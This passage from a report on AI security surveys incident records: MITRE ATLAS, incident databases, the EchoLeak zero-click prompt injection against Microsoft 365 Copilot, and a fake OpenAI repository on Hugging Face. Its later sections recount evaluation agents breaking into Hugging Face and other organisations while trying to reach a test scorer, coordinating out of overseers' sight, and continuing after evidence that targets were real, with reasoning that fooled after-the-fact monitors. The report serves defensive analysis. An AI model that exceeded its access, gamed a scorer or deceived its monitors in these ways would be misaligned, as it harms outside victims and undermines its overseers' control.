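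Counts of reported attacks are a poor guide too, because organisations that check their logs will find more attacks. Questions about access avoid some of these problems, because an engineer doesn't need to know about any attacks to say whether strangers can query a model. But the engineer may still misjudge what counts as access. If asked whether outsiders can reach the training data, someone at the support company would probably think of the password on the ticket archive and answer no, even though customers wrote half of every ticket in it. A survey would get a more accurate answer by asking who wrote the records.

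## Recorded incidents and real attacks

Engineers can tell whether strangers are able to query a model, but only incident records show what strangers did with that access. The main public records are a catalogue of attack techniques, databases that draw on news reports, and accounts that companies and researchers publish after finding an attack or a flaw.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, an American non-profit, describes attacks in ATLAS using tactics, techniques and case studies, which are increasingly detailed. A tactic is something the attacker needs to achieve, such as getting into a system or getting data out. A technique is one way of doing it, and a case study follows a single attack from technique to technique. Most of the tactics come from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry for security analysts, explains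 the two that are specific to AI. "AI Model Access" covers how much of a model the attacker can reach, from a public interface to the weights. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparation, such as training a substitute model to practise on.

The MITRE ATLAS catalogue is growing quickly. Its *Updates* (2025) gives 66 techniques and 33 case studies for the September 2025 release. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, gives 84 techniques and 42 case studies for November. CyberDefenders puts the total by May 2026 at about 101 techniques, or 170 with sub-techniques. Cunningham (2026), of MITRE, reports that a project with industry added more than 20 case studies, though the November count may already include some of them. MITRE now publishes a new release every month.

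These totals show how many methods MITRE has documented, not how often anyone uses them. One technique may represent thousands of attacks or none. Since September 2025, MITRE has therefore given each technique a maturity level. "Feasible" means that it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in an exercise against a realistic system, and "Realized" that a real attacker has used it. The 42 case studies include both incidents and researchers' exercises.

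The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade et al., December 2025) rated ATLAS as not covering systems of several agents and tools, and as only partly covering supply chains. It gave Cisco's own framework full marks on all seven of its criteria. The rating on agents seems harsh, since MITRE had added techniques for attacking agents to ATLAS that September, and is out of date after the 2026 additions.

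### Databases of reported incidents

The AI Incident Database collects "harms or near harms" from AI systems in use, and anyone can submit a report. Its editors number each incident, name the alleged developer, deployer and victims, and attach the press coverage. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) lists 101 incidents added from August to October 2025. Atherton's February 2026 post lists 108 more for November to January, and the August 2026 post lists 148 for May to July. The incident numbers imply that another 109 were added from February to April 2026.

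That is a rise of nearly half in nine months, but the increase may come from more harm, more press coverage or faster editing. Many entries do not involve attacks on AI systems, because the database covers every kind of harm, including fraud with faked videos.

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) concerns a malicious software package that an Anthropic model published during a test. The package ran on 15 real systems, but the database counts it as one incident. Anthropic disclosed it together with two others, and the editors gave each its own number. They didn't know when the incident had happened, so they dated it 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed it. They created the entry on 8 August, too late for the May to July total.

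The OECD runs a monitor that automatically finds events in news articles. In November 2026 it listed about 18,935 "incidents & hazards". A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't done so. One listed hazard comes from an article about the possible use of AI for espionage and cyberattacks, and an AI system wrote the explanation for the label. The total therefore measures news coverage rather than the number of security breaches.

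All these sources miss attacks that nobody noticed or disclosed, as well as those whose victims didn't realise that an AI system was involved. A company that pays a refund it didn't owe after a hostile email may record this as a customer-service mistake or not record it at all.

### EchoLeak

Software companies also publish advisories about flaws in their products, and researchers often find these flaws before criminals do. The best-known advisory on prompt injection concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email and documents. Researchers at the security firm Aim Labs discovered a flaw, which they named EchoLeak, that let an outsider make Copilot disclose a company's data by sending one email to an employee, who didn't have to click on anything.

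*EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes an email attack that got past several safeguards. The email evaded a classifier that Microsoft trained to recognise injected instructions. It then got around the software that removes links from Copilot's answers, so that data could leave the targeted company in a request to an outside address.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Aim Labs told Microsoft about it in January 2025, Microsoft finished the patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, but The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports no evidence that anyone exploited it maliciously.

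In the EchoLeak attack, the classifier was the first safeguard to fail, but the larger weakness was the system's design. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, writes that such attacks become possible whenever one system combines private data, text from outsiders and a way to send data out. He had already seen versions of the attack in a dozen products.

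ETSI's EN 304 223 did not exist at the time of EchoLeak, but two of its provisions would have applied. One is the general duty to withstand adversarial attacks. Microsoft had a classifier and a link filter, so it would have satisfied an assessor who only checked that such controls existed. The other (5.1.2-6) limits a system's permissions to what its function requires. Copilot's function is to search an employee's mail and files, so this provision would have allowed its access to private data. The provision might have blocked the outgoing request if the assessor had counted loading content from outside addresses as a permission. Following the standard would probably not have prevented EchoLeak unless a skilled attacker had also tested the system.

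ETSI's requirement that organisations publish a vulnerability disclosure policy (5.2.2-4) would have helped, because such a policy tells outsiders how to report a flaw. Aim Labs reported this flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it before any known abuse.

The support assistant has all three of Willison's ingredients. The company can't remove the outgoing channel, because the assistant's job is to answer customers, but it can remove the assistant's access to most of the private data by following David C's rule on privileges.

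### A fake OpenAI repository

In May 2026, somebody uploaded a repository to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models, and passed it off as OpenAI's. It became the site's top trending item. Anyone who ran its loading script installed a program that steals information from their computer. Hugging Face removed the repository after a report from the security company HiddenLayer.

CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) reports 244,000 affected users. The figure is uncertain because CipherWatch is a small outlet and the number may have come from a download counter, which would also include repeated downloads, automated downloads, and downloads by people who never ran the script.

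Users trusted a familiar name and a high ranking, neither of which proves who published a file. Automatic scanning might not have caught the attack, because the repository contained little to find. The script fetched the harmful program from another server only when it ran. Scanning the model's weights for backdoors would not have helped, since the danger was in the script.

ETSI requires a risk assessment and due diligence before an organisation uses an outside model (5.1.2-4 and 5.1.2-7). An employee who did this properly would have looked for the model on OpenAI's own website and found no link to this repository. Checking a hash would have worked only if the hash came from OpenAI, because an impostor can publish correct hashes for malicious files. Due diligence would have prevented the harm in organisations that did it, but the standard would not have protected hobbyists on their own computers,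 because it places no duties on them.

### Injection in 2026

No prompt injection case from 2026 has both reliable documentation and a confirmed victim. The closest is an investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks on its user's computer without constant supervision. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) matched ways of attacking OpenClaw to ATLAS techniques and looked for "chokepoint" techniques, which many attacks depend on. Defenders can use these to decide what to block first, but the investigation did not confirm any harm.

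### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious incidents of 2026 had no outside attacker. In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do, but had meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

The agents got around both restrictions through an internal service that supplied them with software packages. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers,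 copied four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some internal data. They later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research network.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the incident to tasks that may have had no solution. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Training had also rewarded some earlier cheating. Agents with an impossible task and no accepted way to give up kept looking for other ways to get a passing score.

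Accounts of the motive differ. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* described the goal as stealing test solutions. METR, which read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most of them wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. These agents already had the answers but expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the break-in gained them nothing. If METR is right, removing the impossible tasks might have removed the motive, but hiding the answers better would not have.

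OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | Monitoring software reported scanning inside the research network; responders traced it to the test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
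| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken over the package service | OpenAI shut the service down, revoked credentials and restarted tests two days later |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | Monitoring software reported unusual account activity | OpenAI began to stop the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

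*OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from IANS, a firm that advises security teams, emphasizes these missed signs. IANS's experts add that OpenAI's report leaves open which standards and controls the industry should adopt.

The evidence is unusually detailed but has limits. Three researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything it read dates from 7 July or later. The outside review therefore covers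 very little about the warnings of May and June, for which OpenAI is the main source.

### The incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models were told that they had no internet access during the tests, but they had it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the tests.

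| Model | What happened | When signs appeared that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target; reached several hundred rows of customer or business data | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package, which was public for about an hour; used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | Argued that the internet was simulated, and continued |
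| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. It withdrew that description on 9 September, after its researchers reran the Mythos 5 case from several points with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model mostly continued until the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers now attribute the incidents partly to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

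The September post also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. That search relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, so it could have missed something too. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

### Guidance without an attacker

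Security standards are usually written to defend against someone who wants to harm the organisation, but no such person was involved in the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The agents were authorised users of the test environment, the company had given them their task, and most of the victims were outsiders. ISO/IEC 27090 barely addresses this situation because it covers only threats to an AI system's owner. EN 304 223 is written for organisations that deploy AI systems, and it is unclear how it would treat a company testing a prototype it never meant to release.

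A threat analysis under either text would have listed the model as an asset to protect from theft and sabotage. It would also have needed to list the same model as a possible intruder with a valid account. The voluntary American practices of October 2026 on uninstructed actions come closer to covering this threat, but their definition leaves some cases in doubt. Here, Anthropic's prompts told the models to break into something and set no limits on where they could look.

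To Hugging Face, the July attack looked like any other network intrusion. Outsiders got in using exposed credentials and unknown flaws, and the usual advice on network defense applied. OpenAI draws a similar conclusion for its own systems, writing that least privilege, separation of networks and strong authentication "remain as vital as ever", though no single control is fully reliable. The table shows how much such controls would have helped.

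| Control | What went wrong | ETSI EN 304 223 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | OpenAI's agents shared one credential for the package service | Requirement (5.1.2-6) | Insufficient alone; agents found another way to exchange messages after OpenAI withdrew the credential |
| Network isolation | Nobody checked that Anthropic's test machines were offline | Covered in general terms by the principle on infrastructure | Anthropic believes it would have prevented all four incidents |
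| Review of logs | Anthropic held transcripts of the January incident for months; OpenAI's monitors of model reasoning did not run on these tests | Keeping logs is a requirement (5.4.2-1); analysing them is advice | OpenAI estimates an alert more than a day before the break-in |
| Incident plan | Staff did not stop the test after the June alert | Requirement (5.2.2-5) | Depends on whether the plan says when to stop |

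OpenAI met the requirement for an incident response plan, and its staff investigated the alerts, but the company still failed. It has since added a rule that can be checked. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A standard could require such a time limit without specifying its length.

Test environments can't always be isolated. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. A test like that needs limits on which systems the agent can contact and a person monitoring it who can end the test.

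Reading a model's reasoning can fail as a safeguard. Anthropic later tested new monitors on the old transcripts. Monitors designed to block actions as they happen caught the Mythos 5 case, but those that reviewed the reasoning afterwards missed it because the model's argument that everything was simulated misled them too.

### What the records say about frequency

Calculating how often attacks succeed requires the total number of attempts, including failures, which incident databases don't record. Anthropic's review, a rare exception, found six harmful runs among the 141,006 it initially examined, or about one in 23,500. That rate comes from tests in which the models were told to attack and ran without their usual safeguards, so it is weak evidence about customers' use of the same models.

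The same behaviour was far more common in experiments. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The recorded and experimental rates can both be right, because the simulation always gave the model a task with no permitted solution and left a forbidden route open, whereas most of the 141,006 runs probably never reached such a point. Such an experiment estimates how likely harm is under those conditions, while the recorded rate also depends on how often the conditions arise.

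The same reasoning partly explains why the records contain hardly any confirmed victims of prompt injection, even though skilled attackers beat most published defences in tests. Few criminals may have tried it so far, or they may find it easier to use stolen passwords. But successful injections can also go unnoticed. The two organisations that Anthropic reached after its July review had not detected the break-ins, although its models had used simple methods such as guessing weak passwords. They learned of the break-ins because Anthropic, unlike a criminal, kept transcripts and told them.

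Records of data poisoning are even scarcer, and a backdoor that nobody has triggered leaves no incident to report. The recorded incidents best fit the view of practitioners who said that attackers take the easiest route. The fake repository needed only a trusted name, and Anthropic's models got in through weak passwords and pages without a login. The exception is OpenAI's agents, which found and combined several previously unknown flaws.

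A company can get a better estimate for its own system by checking a random sample of past cases than by consulting any incident database. For example, if an employee checks 500 randomly chosen refunds from the support desk and finds them all justified, the true share of undue refunds is probably below 0.6%. That figure includes fraud nobody had noticed, whether or not it involved a prompt injection.
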